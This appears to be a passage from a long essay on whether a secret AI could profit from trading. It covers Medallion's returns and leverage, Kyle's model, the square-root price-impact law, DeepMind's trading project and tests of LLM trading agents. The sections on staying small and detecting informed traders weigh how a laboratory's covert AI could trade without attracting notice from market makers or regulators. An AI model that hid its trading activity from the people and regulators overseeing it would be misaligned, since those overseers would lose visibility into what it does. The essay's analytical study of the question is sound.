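A correlation of 0.01 between bets is too small to notice in any one pair, but it makes 10,000 bets only about as good as 100 independent ones. Making more bets doesn't help much, since a million bets at that correlation still give a ratio of only 0.15.

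This is why Medallion buys some shares and sells others short at the same time. If it owns shares in one oil company and has shorted another, a fall in the price of oil loses it money on the first and makes it money on the second. It is then betting mostly on how the two shares perform relative to each other.

The method failed for a few days in August 2007, during the "Quant Quake" described in the first section, when normally unrelated positions all lost money together. Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of the fund. Its managers were about to sell too when the market turned. Teitelbaum reports that the fund gained 3.9% for the month, and it finished the year up 85.9%.

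That month Simons wrote to investors in another Renaissance fund that hedge funds elsewhere "undoubtedly shared" some of its signals. An AI that found entirely new patterns would be less exposed to such crowding, but it would probably also find many of the patterns other funds already use.

The problem is much worse for investors who bet on a single idea. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, ran a hedge fund called Situational Awareness that concentrated on AI companies. On July 24, 2026, he told his investors that the fund had made 439% after fees in six months. Six days later, Citadel, a far larger hedge fund, bought a big part of the fund's shares in a forced sale.

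Aaron Brown's column *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (2026) argues that the return showed the fund was borrowing too much. Brown imagines a very good AI portfolio that beats cash by 40% a year, with a volatility of 50%. The Kelly criterion sets the best leverage at the excess return divided by the square of the volatility, which is 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 times. With that leverage, the fund's expected growth would be about 17% in half a year. A return of 439% would occur less than once in a century, so Brown thinks it much more likely that the fund bet too much and was lucky for a while.

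Brown infers this from the return, not from the fund's accounts, so his argument is suggestive rather than conclusive. But he is surely right about the structure. Citadel probably borrowed more than Situational Awareness ever did, and it survived because it spread the money across thousands of positions. Aschenbrenner may even have been right about AI. A laboratory that bets on its own unreleased model would be in much the same situation as he was.

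### Zuckerman's answer to Cornell

Cornell looked for an ordinary explanation of Medallion's returns by testing whether they were a reward for taking some well-known kind of risk and by asking other academics and fund managers. He also considered superior trading skill, but concluded that the returns stretch "that explanation to the limit". Kenneth French, one of the professors he consulted, suggested that Renaissance is simply better than everyone else.

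Zuckerman found the returns less puzzling and told Whyte that Cornell had overlooked "ample and cheap leverage". Lenders will lend large sums at low rates to a fund that rarely loses money, and Medallion's Sharpe ratio is very high.

Arithmetic supports him. If we leave out interest, a fund with five times leverage needs to make only about 13% a year on its positions to return 66%. Plenty of investors have made 13% in a good year, but with that much leverage, a 20% fall in their positions would have left them with nothing. Even a very steady fund can lose a lot in a week this way. Medallion's loss of a fifth in August 2007 corresponds to a loss of about 4% on its positions at five times leverage.

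Zuckerman has therefore explained how 13% becomes 66%, but the steadiness of the returns still needs explaining. He attributes this to factors including talent, data, management and a willingness to stay small. These explanations are plausible, but no outsider can test them without knowing the fund's trading signals.

A hedge fund consultant who read Cornell's paper had a different objection. He said Medallion is really a technology business that needs some capital, so its percentage return is a poor comparison with those of ordinary investment funds. Nobody would be surprised if a software company earned 66% on its founders' money. This seems right, and it means the interesting number is how many dollars the strategy can earn.

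### The limit on size

Simons decided almost from the start that too much money would destroy the fund's returns, because larger orders move prices further (see the next section). Renaissance stopped taking new money from outsiders in 1993. In 2005 it made the remaining outsiders leave (Fortune obituary of Simons, 2024). By 2016 the firm was keeping the fund at $9 billion to $10 billion, about twice its size a decade earlier.

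Renaissance pays out Medallion's profits to keep the fund from growing. Fortune says it did so every year, and Bloomberg says every six months. The fund made more than 29% after fees every year between 2010 and 2018, and it was still about the same size at the end.

The limit prevents Medallion's profits from compounding inside the fund. A $10 billion fund that compounded at 63% a year would hold about $1.3 trillion after ten years. Medallion instead makes perhaps $6.6 billion in a typical year, pays it out to its owners, and makes roughly the same again the next year. The owners become very rich, but their wealth can't keep growing at that rate unless they find an equally good investment elsewhere. Rekenthaler points out that they almost certainly can't.

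The limit applies to the signals that Renaissance has found. A better forecaster might find more signals, or ones that work with larger sums, but the firm's own attempt to do this suggests that it is hard.

### The funds for outsiders

In August 2005 Renaissance opened the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) to outside investors. Medallion's positions are mostly short-lived, but RIEF keeps its shares for months or longer, and Simons said that it could in theory manage $100 billion. The firm later added Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha (RIDA). Both come from the firm that built Medallion, and neither has done nearly as well:

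| Year | Medallion | RIEF | RIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| 2018 | 76% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| 2020 | 76% | double-digit loss | double-digit loss |
| 2024 | 30% | 22.7% | 15.6% |
| 2026, to the end of October | not public | 12.3% | 22.4% |

These numbers come from press reports, which don't always say whether returns are before or after fees. Rekenthaler gives the 25% for 2016 as a return after fees, which can't be right if the fund made more than 29% after fees in every year from 2010 to 2018. The 76% for 2018 is probably before fees, and the firm's highest fees would reduce it to about 40%.

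The 30% figure for 2024 comes from Zuckerman. Hedgeweek repeats it and puts the fund's size at around $12 billion. Medallion made about $3.6 billion that year if the 30% is before fees, or about $7 billion if it is after the highest fees. Its returns for 2025 and 2026 don't seem to be public. RIEF was up only 2.34% for 2025 by the end of November, according to Taub's (2025) *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*. The 2026 results are from Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

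The gap between Medallion and the other funds was widest in 2020. As the pandemic spread that March, RIEF lost 17% and RIDA lost 13% (investingLive, *Not even the greatest hedge fund in history dodged the rout in March*, 2020). Cornell called the gap "really surprising" (Whyte, *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*, 2020).

The way the funds trade makes this less surprising. The Economist explains that prices are furthest out of line over very short periods, so a model has the best chance of being right there, but trades over such periods can also absorb the least money. A trader who holds shares for a day can make the same kind of bet 250 times a year, while one who holds them for six months can make it twice. If their bets are equally good, the first trader's ratio is about eleven times the second's by the square-root rule above.

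The comparison is slightly unfair to RIEF, which aims for a good return relative to its risk. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* (2025) describes a target for the fund to move no more than 0.4% for every 1% move in the American market. Still, the firm with the best forecasting record in finance has spent twenty years trying to invest larger sums, and the resulting funds have been fairly ordinary.

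### Keeping the method secret

There is little secrecy inside Renaissance. Researchers meet every Tuesday to discuss new ideas, and Simons encouraged newcomers to read the files on past strategies, including the failures. He thought people did better work when they knew what everyone else was doing. If a laboratory let each employee see only part of its trading system, any one employee would pose less of a risk, but the laboratory would lose this advantage.

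Renaissance protects its methods by keeping people from leaving or talking. Gilbert and Rosenthal say that employees sign lifetime non-disclosure agreements. A quarter of each person's pay goes into Medallion and stays there for four years. The strongest incentive to stay is probably access to the fund, which is open only to people at the firm and a few others close to it. Harvey thinks this is why Renaissance's old ideas have lasted so long, whereas employees of most hedge funds change jobs and take the ideas with them.

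Two Renaissance researchers, Alexander Belopolsky and Pavel Volfbeyn, moved to Millennium, a rival hedge fund, in 2003. Bloomberg's later profile says they announced their departure after negotiating large bonuses and a share of their own profits. But Teitelbaum says Renaissance fired them for refusing to sign contracts that would have barred them from working for competitors. Renaissance sued both men, accusing them of taking trade secrets. They denied it, and the parties eventually settled out of court.

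The lawsuit revealed a little of the information it was meant to protect. In July 2007 the court published a heavily redacted decision that mentioned three strategies Renaissance had explored. One involved swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of payments for another. Another used an electronic system that matches buyers and sellers anonymously. The third used the exchanges' limit order books, which list offers to buy or sell at a stated price. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, explained to Teitelbaum how a fund might use such a list. If a share trades at $15.05 and someone is waiting to sell a large number of shares at $15, a fund could sell short at $15.01 and profit if the price falls.

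Rivals may have learned something from this, but a description of a strategy is much less useful than a working system with several million lines of code. Medallion's returns after fees averaged more than 40% a year in the decade after the two men left.

The official filings reveal even less. *Renaissance Technologies Depot*, an article on the German website AktienCheck, reviews the list of American shareholdings that Renaissance filed for the third quarter of 2026. The firm closed more than 1,100 positions, opened almost 570 and sold 99.7% of its Nvidia shares a few weeks before their price collapsed. A quarterly list doesn't show why the firm sold or what it did the following week, so nobody can tell from it whether the models predicted the collapse.

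### The tax dispute

Renaissance's most damaging exposure came from its taxes. In July 2014 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on "basket options", which Renaissance had bought from Deutsche Bank and Barclays. They worked roughly like this:

1. The bank opened an account and held a large collection of shares in its own name.
2. Renaissance paid the bank a fraction of the value of the shares, and the bank put up the rest.
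3. Renaissance's computers decided what the account bought and sold, often many times a day.
4. After more than a year, Renaissance cashed in the option and received the profits of the account.
5. It then paid tax at the lower rate for investments held longer than a year, although the trades inside the account had lasted a much shorter time.

The subcommittee argued that the option was a pretence, since Renaissance controlled the account as an owner would. It estimated that the firm had avoided more than $6 billion in tax. It also objected to the borrowing, because a broker's ordinary loan covers only about half the price of a share and the banks had lent far more. Renaissance insisted that the arrangement was legal. In September 2021 Simons, Mercer and other current and former insiders settled with the tax authority, reportedly for up to $7 billion, including interest and penalties.

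The options also put a bank's name on Medallion's trades, which made them harder for other traders to identify. But the banks knew, the tax authority found out, and the Senate then described the whole arrangement in public. The investigators learned how Renaissance borrowed and how much it had made, but the trading signals stayed secret because they were irrelevant to the tax. Since the tax savings drew the investigation, a trader who wanted to avoid scrutiny of its profits would have done better to pay the higher rate.

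## How trading moves prices and limits profit

Renaissance keeps Medallion small because larger orders move prices further. The size of this effect determines how much any secret forecaster could earn. An economic model of a trader who knows more than everyone else explains why such a trader restricts their trading. Physicists have since measured how prices moved during millions of real orders, and their results give a rough limit on profit.

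### Kyle's model

In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle published a model of how someone with private knowledge should trade. In the model, one informed trader knows what a share will be worth, and the noise traders' combined order is random. A market maker sees only the total of all the orders, not who sent them, and fills them all at one price. Competition forces the market maker to break even on average, so it sets the price at its best estimate of the share's value given that total.

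Suppose the share costs $100. The market maker's uncertainty about the share's value has a standard deviation of $2, and the noise traders' combined order has a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. The market maker moves the price by a fixed amount, λ (lambda), for each share in the total order.

Noise traders' orders average zero, so an informed trader who buys x shares expects to pay 100 + λx for each of them. If the share is really worth v, the expected profit is

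x × (v − 100 − λx)

which is largest when x = (v − 100) / 2λ. In other words, the trader buys until the order has moved the price halfway to the true value.

The market maker expects this and chooses λ accordingly. If λ is too low, it loses more to the informed trader than it earns from the noise traders. If λ is too high, it makes a profit and a competitor undercuts it. It breaks even only when

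λ = uncertainty about value / (2 × volatility of noise trading)

With these numbers λ is $2 / 200,000, or one cent for every 1,000 shares. The trader then buys 50,000 shares for each dollar by which the share is too cheap, or sells 50,000 for each dollar by which it is too expensive. The expected profit, averaged over all the values the share might have, is

½ × volatility of noise trading × uncertainty about value = ½ × 100,000 × $2 = $100,000

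A share worth $102 happens to give the same figure. The trader buys 100,000 shares, expects to push the price to $101, and makes a dollar on each. As in the first section's example, the trader buys no more because every extra share raises the price of all the others, and an order twice this size would leave no profit.

The trader's wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so a trader with ten times the money would place the same order. Twice as much noise trading would double the profit, all of which comes from the noise traders' losses. Bouchaud (2022) notes in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* that the market would stop working without noise traders.

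The informed trader's orders have the same standard deviation as the noise traders' combined order, 100,000 shares. Trading on this scale hides the informed trader among the noise traders, but the price still reveals enough to halve the market maker's uncertainty, measured as a variance. In Kyle's version with many small rounds of trading, the trader spreads the order out. The expected profit doubles to $200,000, and by the end the price reflects everything the trader knew.

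Kyle's model assumes the market maker knows that an informed trader exists and how good the trader's information usually is. A secret AI would violate that assumption. Suppose market makers are used to informed traders whose knowledge is worth $1 in the formula, but the secret AI's knowledge is worth $2. The market maker sets λ at half the correct value, so the AI's owner trades twice as much as they would at the correct value, and their expected profit in a single round is $200,000 instead of $100,000. Noise traders lose only $50,000 of this, and the market maker loses the other $150,000. Once the market maker notices its losses, it can raise λ until they stop, even if it knows nothing about AI.

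### The square-root law

In Kyle's model an order that is twice as large moves the price twice as far. Real metaorders (large orders split into many small ones) follow a curve instead:

impact = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Here Y is not far from 1. Under this square-root law, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

Even small orders move prices a surprising amount. With Y = 1, an order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by a tenth of its daily volatility. According to Bouchaud, traders in the 1980s assumed that buying 2% of a day's volume would move the price by perhaps 0.01%. Under the square-root law, the move would be 0.14% for a share with a daily volatility of 2%, using the Y of about 0.5 that he gives for American shares.

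The best evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used the Tokyo Stock Exchange's own records of every account's orders from January 2012 to November 2019. They treated a run of consecutive buy orders (or sell orders) from one trader as a single metaorder and kept only stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders. Because the exchange changed its trading system in 2015, they treated each stock's data before and after the change as separate series, for a total of 2,299.

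For each series they estimated the exponent, which is 0.5 for a square root and 1 for a straight line. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 between series. They then applied the same method to a simulated market in which the exponent was exactly 0.5, and again got 0.489, with almost as much spread. The small shortfall from 0.5 and most of the variation therefore seem to come from the measurement. The average coefficient, which corresponds to Y, was 0.842. When they measured the 1,293 most active traders one by one, the average exponent was 0.493, though individual traders varied much more.

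Evidence from other markets is less complete, but the results are similar. *Market Impact* (Said, 2022) lists nine earlier studies of shares, futures, options and Bitcoin, which found exponents between 0.4 and 0.6.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the law on Apple shares over 178 trading days between December 2024 and August 2025. The public data don't show who placed which order, so Vasaikar had to guess which orders belonged together. He treated each stretch of at least a minute in which buying or selling clearly dominated as one metaorder, and found 1,012 of them in the first 20 days. He estimated an exponent of 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.66, and a coefficient of 0.69. This method lumps different traders' orders together, which makes the coefficient too high. Earlier research he cites found that it was too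 high by a factor of about two, so he also gives a corrected value of 0.34.

This is one author's work on one share, so I give it much less weight than the Tokyo results. Vasaikar reports that the price moved in the same direction as the order 86% of the time, but that isn't very informative because he selected periods of one-sided buying or selling. The results do rule out a straight line, though, and suggest that the law still held in a large American share in 2025.

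### Hiding an order doesn't make it cheaper

The formula includes the order's size but not how long the order takes to execute. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of trading while it is being executed and the other 1%. Many theories predict that the second order, which is faster, will move the price about three times as far, but the paper reports that the data show no such difference.

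*The two square root laws of market impact* (Durin, Rosenbaum and Szymanski, 2023) uses a formula in which very slow orders cost less to execute. If this formula is right, a patient trader saves money as well as attracting less attention. Data from Tokyo count against it, at least for the orders that traders usually place. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues sorted metaorders by how long they took in *The "double" square-root law* (2025), and orders of all durations fell on the same curve.

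Splitting a purchase among several brokers can hide the owner, but it doesn't reduce the impact either. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied about 7.7 million orders that institutional investors placed in American shares between January 2007 and June 2010. A model in which prices respond to the sum of all orders fitted the data better than one in which they respond to each order separately. Ten accounts that each buy 0.1% of the day's volume therefore move the price about as far as one account that buys 1%, and their owner pays about the same.

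Price impact also depends on what other traders are doing. If other funds are already buying 1% of the day's volume on the same forecast, the price will rise by about a tenth of its daily volatility, however little the newcomer buys. If an AI's forecasts overlapped with those of existing funds, the price would often have moved before the AI traded, so forecasts that nobody else has are worth more.

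### Why nobody agrees on the cause

In Kyle's model, the market maker raises the price in response to buying because a buyer might have private information. The rival view is that buying itself pushes prices up, regardless of what anyone knows.

Maitrier and colleagues tested this by shuffling the traders' identities in the Tokyo records. The trades stayed in their original sequence, but each "metaorder" now combined trades by unrelated people, so it no longer reflected anyone's plan or forecast. The shuffled metaorders followed the same square-root curve as the real ones. In a related experiment in 2010 and 2011, Capital Fund Management (CFM), the Paris hedge fund where Bouchaud works, traded at random and found that its trades had the same short-term impact as everyone else's.

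These results count against theories in which market participants recognise individual metaorders and judge how much each buyer knows. They are weaker evidence against Kyle's model, in which the market maker also raises the price for an uninformed buyer because it can't distinguish them from an informed one. But the model's prediction that price impact is proportional to order size clearly doesn't fit the data.

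One mechanical explanation is the "latent order book" described in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues, 2018). Most people who would sell at a somewhat higher price haven't placed an order yet. Most of those willing to sell very near the current price have already sold, so few sellers remain there, and their number grows with distance from the price. If it grows linearly, the total volume on offer up to a distance d grows with d², and a buyer who wants Q shares has to push the price up in proportion to √Q.

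The theory works best for orders that make up a large part of trading, but researchers usually observe the law in small orders. To reconcile the two, the theory's supporters had to assume that patient investors account for only about 1/300 of the volume. Maitrier and colleagues estimate that these investors account for roughly half of the volume in Tokyo.

Bonart, who helped develop the latent order book, now prefers another explanation, which he gives in *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026). Price changes have to be nearly unpredictable, or somebody would profit from the pattern. He argues that this must hold whether or not any particular trader is in the market. The trader's own effect on the price must then be unpredictable too, like a random walk, and a random walk of n steps typically ends about √n steps from where it began.

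Bouchaud and colleagues object that a random walk goes down as often as up, while buying pushes the price up on average. For a random walk to produce that average rise, they say, market participants would have to know when each order started, and anonymous trades don't show this. They also derive a test from one reading of Bonart's theory, under which a single order placed long after the trader's previous one shouldn't follow the law. CFM's isolated orders apparently do follow it, though Bouchaud and colleagues are rechecking their data. I find the objection convincing, but they still prefer the latent order book as the alternative, and they admit that its problem is unsolved.

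Who is right matters a lot to a secret forecaster. If impact is mechanical, a trader with brilliant forecasts pays the same to trade as one with poor forecasts, and the formula can be trusted. If Bonart is right, impact is closer to linear for traders with strong short-term forecasts. He also warns that earlier measurements "may become useless" after a real change in trading style or in the amount of money at work, and an AI that traded unlike anyone before it would bring such a change.

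The law also has undisputed limits. Bucci and colleagues found that it held for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. For smaller orders, the impact was closer to linear. Above 10% it levelled off or even fell, probably because investors tend to buy that much when someone else is selling heavily, which holds the price down. Someone who had to buy a quarter of the day's volume on an ordinary day might move the price much further. In Tokyo most orders are between 0.1% and 1% of the day's volume, so evidence about very large ones is scarce.

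### The most profitable order

The square-root law gives a limit on profit in a few steps. A trader who buys gradually pays less than the final price, because the early purchases happen before the price has moved far. The average of √x between 0 and 1 is two thirds, so the average cost is two thirds of the final impact. Said derives the same ratio. For an order of size Q in a market with daily volume V,

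profit = Q × (edge − ⅔ × Y × volatility × √(Q/V))

This is largest when

Q = V × (edge / (Y × volatility))²

and the profit is then Q × edge / 3. Durin and colleagues also find that the best order grows with the square of the edge.

At this size the price has moved by the whole edge, whereas Kyle's trader stops when it has moved by half, because he pays one price for the whole order. Someone who buys in small pieces has already paid for the earlier ones, so the next piece is worth buying as long as the price is still below the forecast.

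For a share with a daily volume of $1 billion and a daily volatility of 2%, with Y set at 1, an edge of 0.3% gives a best order of (0.003 / 0.02)² = 2.25% of the day's volume, or $22.5 million. The profit is $22.5 million × 0.3% / 3 = $22,500. The strategy's capacity, the order size at which impact uses up the edge, is 2.25 times the best order, or about $51 million.

An edge of 0.3% is already very good. If the price can only rise or fall by 2%, a trader has to be right 57.5% of the time to get it, compared with the 50.75% that Mercer reportedly claimed for Medallion. An edge of 1% would require being right 75% of the time. At that edge, the best order would be a quarter of the day's volume, far outside the range in which anyone has tested the law, so the $833,000 profit the formula gives is little more than a guess.

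The result is also sensitive to Y. With Bouchaud's value of 0.5 for American shares, the best order and the profit are both four times as large.

To collect the profit in cash, the trader normally has to sell, which pushes the price down. Suppose selling costs as much as buying. A trader who ignored the cost of selling and bought $22.5 million worth would pay 0.2% each way, or 0.4% in total, for an edge of 0.3%, and lose $22,500. A trader who planned for both costs would buy only a quarter as much, $5.6 million, and earn about $5,600. A trader can avoid part of the selling cost by selling slowly to people who want to buy anyway, or by using a contract that pays out in cash when it expires.

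A profit of a few thousand dollars per bet adds up because the trader can repeat the bet. If the trader had a 0.3% edge on every one of a set of shares with a combined daily volume of $500 billion, 250 days a year, the profit would be about $2.8 billion a year before exit costs and $700 million after them, or four times those amounts with Y at 0.5. Medallion's typical $6.6 billion a year is within this range. This slightly supports the formula, although with so many assumptions the agreement could easily be luck.

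The yearly figure also assumes that purchases and sales roughly balance. Bouchaud reports an estimate by the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen that a dollar spent on one company's shares raises the company's market value by about a dollar, while a dollar spent on the whole stock market raises the market's value by about five dollars. If a laboratory were convinced that AI would lift all shares and bought across the market, the effect of its own trades on prices would therefore limit its profit much sooner than if it bought some shares and sold others.

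### What it costs to stay small

The best order grows with the square of the edge, and the profit grows with its cube. A forecaster who becomes twice as good should trade four times as much and can earn eight times as much. But the bigger order is also easier to notice. A trader who wanted to stay hidden might therefore set a limit, for example never buying more than 1% of a day's volume. The table shows what this would cost for the same share, with Y at 1 and before exit costs:

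| Edge | Best order | Share of the day's volume | Profit | Profit with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.5 million | 0.25% | $833 | $833 |
| 0.3% | $22.5 million | 2.25% | $22,500 | $16,667 |
| 0.6% | $90 million | 9% | $180,000 | $46,667 |
| 1% | $250 million | 25% | $833,333 | $86,667 |

The better the AI is at forecasting, the larger the share of its profit it has to give up to look ordinary. The limit costs nothing when the edge is small, about a quarter of the profit when the edge is 0.3%, and about 90% when it is 1%.

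A trader can avoid this by spreading out the purchases if the forecast is slow. If the price will take 25 days to reflect the AI's forecast, the trader can buy 1% of the volume each day and end up with the same $250 million position. Since impact hardly depends on how long an order takes, this should cost about the same as buying everything in a day. However, the trader bears the risk of holding the shares for longer, and other people may work out the forecast in the meantime. A forecast of this afternoon's price leaves no time to spread out the purchases. A laboratory that cared about secrecy would therefore benefit from looking for forecasts that stay unknown for weeks, although Renaissance's funds for outsiders suggest that these are harder to find.

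### Detecting an informed trader

Nobody would probably notice an order for 1% of the volume from the price alone, because it moves the price by only about a tenth of what the share typically moves in a day. When Bucci and colleagues fitted their formula to the institutional orders in their data, those orders explained only about 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes. The law describes an average over a great many orders, and ordinary price movements hide the effect of any single one.

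The sequence of trades reveals more, because a large buyer causes a slight excess of purchases. But purchases tend to come in runs even without that buyer, because many other people also split up their orders. Bouchaud and colleagues calculate that an order must contain very roughly 1/p³ small trades before its start can be distinguished from this background, where p is the order's share of trading. That is about 1,000 trades for an order that makes up 10% of trading, and about a million for one that makes up 1%.

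For a share that trades 20,000 times a day, an observer would need about half a day to detect the larger order and about 20 years to detect the smaller one. These estimates come from a simplified model in which the observer sees only whether each trade was a purchase or a sale. Someone who also studied the size and timing of trades would do better, and Durin and colleagues think that sophisticated firms can detect large orders with machine learning. Tóth and colleagues accept that this may work against unsophisticated traders, but they would be surprised if anyone could systematically detect CFM's orders.

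Maitrier and colleagues found that traders in Tokyo wait longer between the small trades in an order when the order is larger. The average wait rises from about 25 seconds for tiny orders to about 150 seconds for orders of 1% of the day's volume. The researchers think the traders are trying not to alert market makers.

Another approach is to look for the market maker's reaction. If market makers fear informed traders, they should charge more when such traders are active, and λ should rise. Economists have built several measures on this idea, but the measures are hard to test because researchers rarely know for certain when an informed trader was active.

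*Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Vyacheslav Fos, 2015) identifies informed trades from the disclosures of activist investors, who buy a stake in a company to press for changes. The share price usually rises when the public learns of the stake, so while activists are still buying, they know something valuable that the market doesn't. When they disclose a stake above 5%, they must also list their recent trades, which shows exactly which days they bought on.

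On days when activists were buying, the standard measures of informed trading were lower than usual, even though the purchases pushed prices up. Collin-Dufresne and Fos give two reasons. The activists chose days when they could easily buy a lot of shares without moving the price much, and they often used limit orders, which name a price and wait for a seller to accept it. Kyle's trader can't do either, because the model has a constant amount of noise trading and only one way to place an order. A capable AI could presumably do both at least as well as the activists.

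Later work has done better by starting from known cases. In *Informed Trading Intensity* (2024), Vincent Bogousslavsky, Fos and Dmitriy Muravyev trained a machine-learning model on the activists' disclosed trades to learn which combinations of volume, volatility and other market data accompanied informed buying. Their measure also rises before company results, takeovers and other news, which suggests it detects more than activists' trades.

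However, a model trained on activist investors' trades will find people who trade like activists. Activists buy one company's shares for weeks, while an AI with small edges in thousands of stocks would hold each position briefly and sell as often as it bought. Nobody has a list of confirmed trades by a secret AI to train a model on. Even a perfect score for every stock on every day would show only that someone with better information was trading. Identifying that trader would require the named account records that regulators can demand.

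## DeepMind's trading project and tests of AI traders

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent several years trying to apply its technology to financial markets. The public learned of the project only in November 2025.

DeepMind's trading project began with talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. In December 2015 a BlackRock team met Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, in London. According to notes of the meeting, Hassabis called DeepMind "an Apollo programme" that would first solve intelligence and then everything else. One person familiar with the talks said the discussion of markets that followed sounded "grubby" by comparison. The two sides kept talking, and notes from a later conversation describe a planned project called DeepTick, which would use AI to trade.

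DeepMind then decided to do the research without BlackRock. More than 20 researchers and engineers worked on it under Joe Fenton, a product manager with a background in physics and corporate finance. Former employees said markets proved difficult even for AI, though one of them said the system sometimes beat the market in simulations.

Trading profits could have helped DeepMind gain independence from Google. When Google reorganised under a holding company, Alphabet, in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate business within Alphabet. Alphabet executives refused, partly because DeepMind's only customer was Google. Trading could have brought in income without any customers. In 2017, Hassabis and other leaders were still telling staff that they planned to break away.

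DeepMind needed a lot of money, but others have earned more by trading. It used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for its running costs in the five years to 2024, well after the trading project ended. That is about $1.9 billion a year, less than a third of what Medallion makes in a typical year.

Accounts of how the project ended differ. Three people who knew about it said in 2025 that Hassabis's focus was elsewhere, and one said that it "fizzled out". The writer Sebastian Mallaby wrote in March 2026 that the project ended because of Google's wariness and made no money. Both accounts could be true. But if Google's wariness was decisive, a laboratory with a large parent company may need that company's permission to trade, however good its forecasts are.

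The project stayed out of the press for about ten years, although BlackRock and more than 20 employees knew something about it. This is weak evidence that a laboratory could hide a successful trading project, because a project that earns nothing leaves no profits for anyone to notice.

### Why a good simulation proves little

Trading simulations are usually backtests, which replay past prices and calculate what a strategy would have earned. DeepMind's occasional success in simulation is less impressive than it sounds, because backtests mislead in several ways.

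The oldest problem is testing too many strategies. Suppose a team tests 100 unrelated strategies on one year of prices. None has any edge, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the measured ratio will typically be off by about 1 through luck. The best of the hundred will show a ratio of about 2.5, which looks excellent. With five years of prices, the best will still show about 1.1.

Systems built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have even more settings to adjust, such as the wording of the instructions and the number of AI "analysts" that debate each trade. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites FinMem, which had a reported gain of 23.26% on Microsoft shares but lost 22.04% when other researchers changed the dates slightly and included trading costs.

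Trading costs alone can turn a profit into a loss. If buying and selling a share costs 0.1% in total, a system that does this with all its money every trading day loses about 25% of its capital a year to costs (250 days × 0.1%). The same paper notes that the published returns of three other systems (405%, 114% and 52.8%) leave out costs. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) cites a one-year reproduction of a fourth system, TradingAgents, on five shares, in which costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

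Many backtests also assume that every order goes through in full at the closing price. Real orders wait, go through only in part, or move the price. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) points out that these effects differ between strategies, because some trade much more often than others. The assumption can therefore change which AI looks best as well as how good they all look. Researchers also often choose their shares from companies that still exist, which leaves out the ones that failed.

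A language model's training data may also include the outcomes it is asked to predict. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses the camera company Kodak as an example. In July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose more than tenfold in two days. A model trained on later text was probably trained on reports of this rise. If a researcher gives it the original headline and asks what the shares will do next, it may repeat the rise from its training data instead of forecasting it.

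The paper tests for this problem, called lookahead bias, by comparing events before and after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The statistical sign of remembered outcomes collapses for events after the cutoff, whose outcomes can't be in the training text. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites similar evidence from the FINSABER testing framework, in which much of the apparent stock-picking profit of language models vanished after researchers corrected for lookahead bias and for failed companies missing from the data.

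The same problem weakens Claude's good result in the Elm Wealth experiment described in the first section, because Claude's training data presumably covered some of the days it traded on.

Each remedy has a drawback. Researchers can hide company names, as the Tsinghua team did in the test that Klement described, but a model may still recognise a company from other details. They can train a new model only on text from before the test period, but this is expensive. They can also test only on events after the model's training cutoff, which removes the bias but leaves little data, since AI developers release new models every few months.

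### Tests on live prices

The strongest tests use prices that don't exist yet when the model makes its decision. Nof1, a technology start-up, has run two rounds of a contest called Alpha Arena. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* covers the first, and Business Standard covers the second. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) published records from two platforms they run, where users set up AI agents to trade for them. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) and *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used practice accounts with live prices and imaginary money.

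| Test | Period | Costs counted | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | Just over two weeks, Oct–Nov 2025 | Trading fees | Two of six models made money; together they lost 28% | None |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares | Four contests of two weeks | Real trading | 6 of 32 results were profitable; about a third of the money was gone | None |
| First platform, 3,505 accounts with real money | Feb 26–Mar 18, 2026 | 2.3% per trade | 16.2% of accounts made money; the median account lost about half | None |
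| Second platform, mostly practice accounts | From June 8, 2026 | 0.055% per trade | Lost $217,000 in seven weeks | 41% of trades won, against 50% for human customers of the same exchange |
| *CLQT* | A year of past data, then four weeks live | Realistic costs | Beat cautious portfolios | Did not clearly beat the index |
| *Inside the Trading Loop* | Mar 11–Aug 28, 2026 | Practice account at a broker | Gained 34.5% | An S&P 500 fund gained 14.4% |

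Contests lasting two weeks are far too short to identify a good trader. Even a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 would lose money in about 35% of two-week periods, because its expected gain over two weeks is only 2 × √(2/52), or about 0.39, standard deviations. About a week before the end of the first Alpha Arena contest, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had both doubled their money, but Qwen finished with a gain of 22% and DeepSeek with a gain of 5%.

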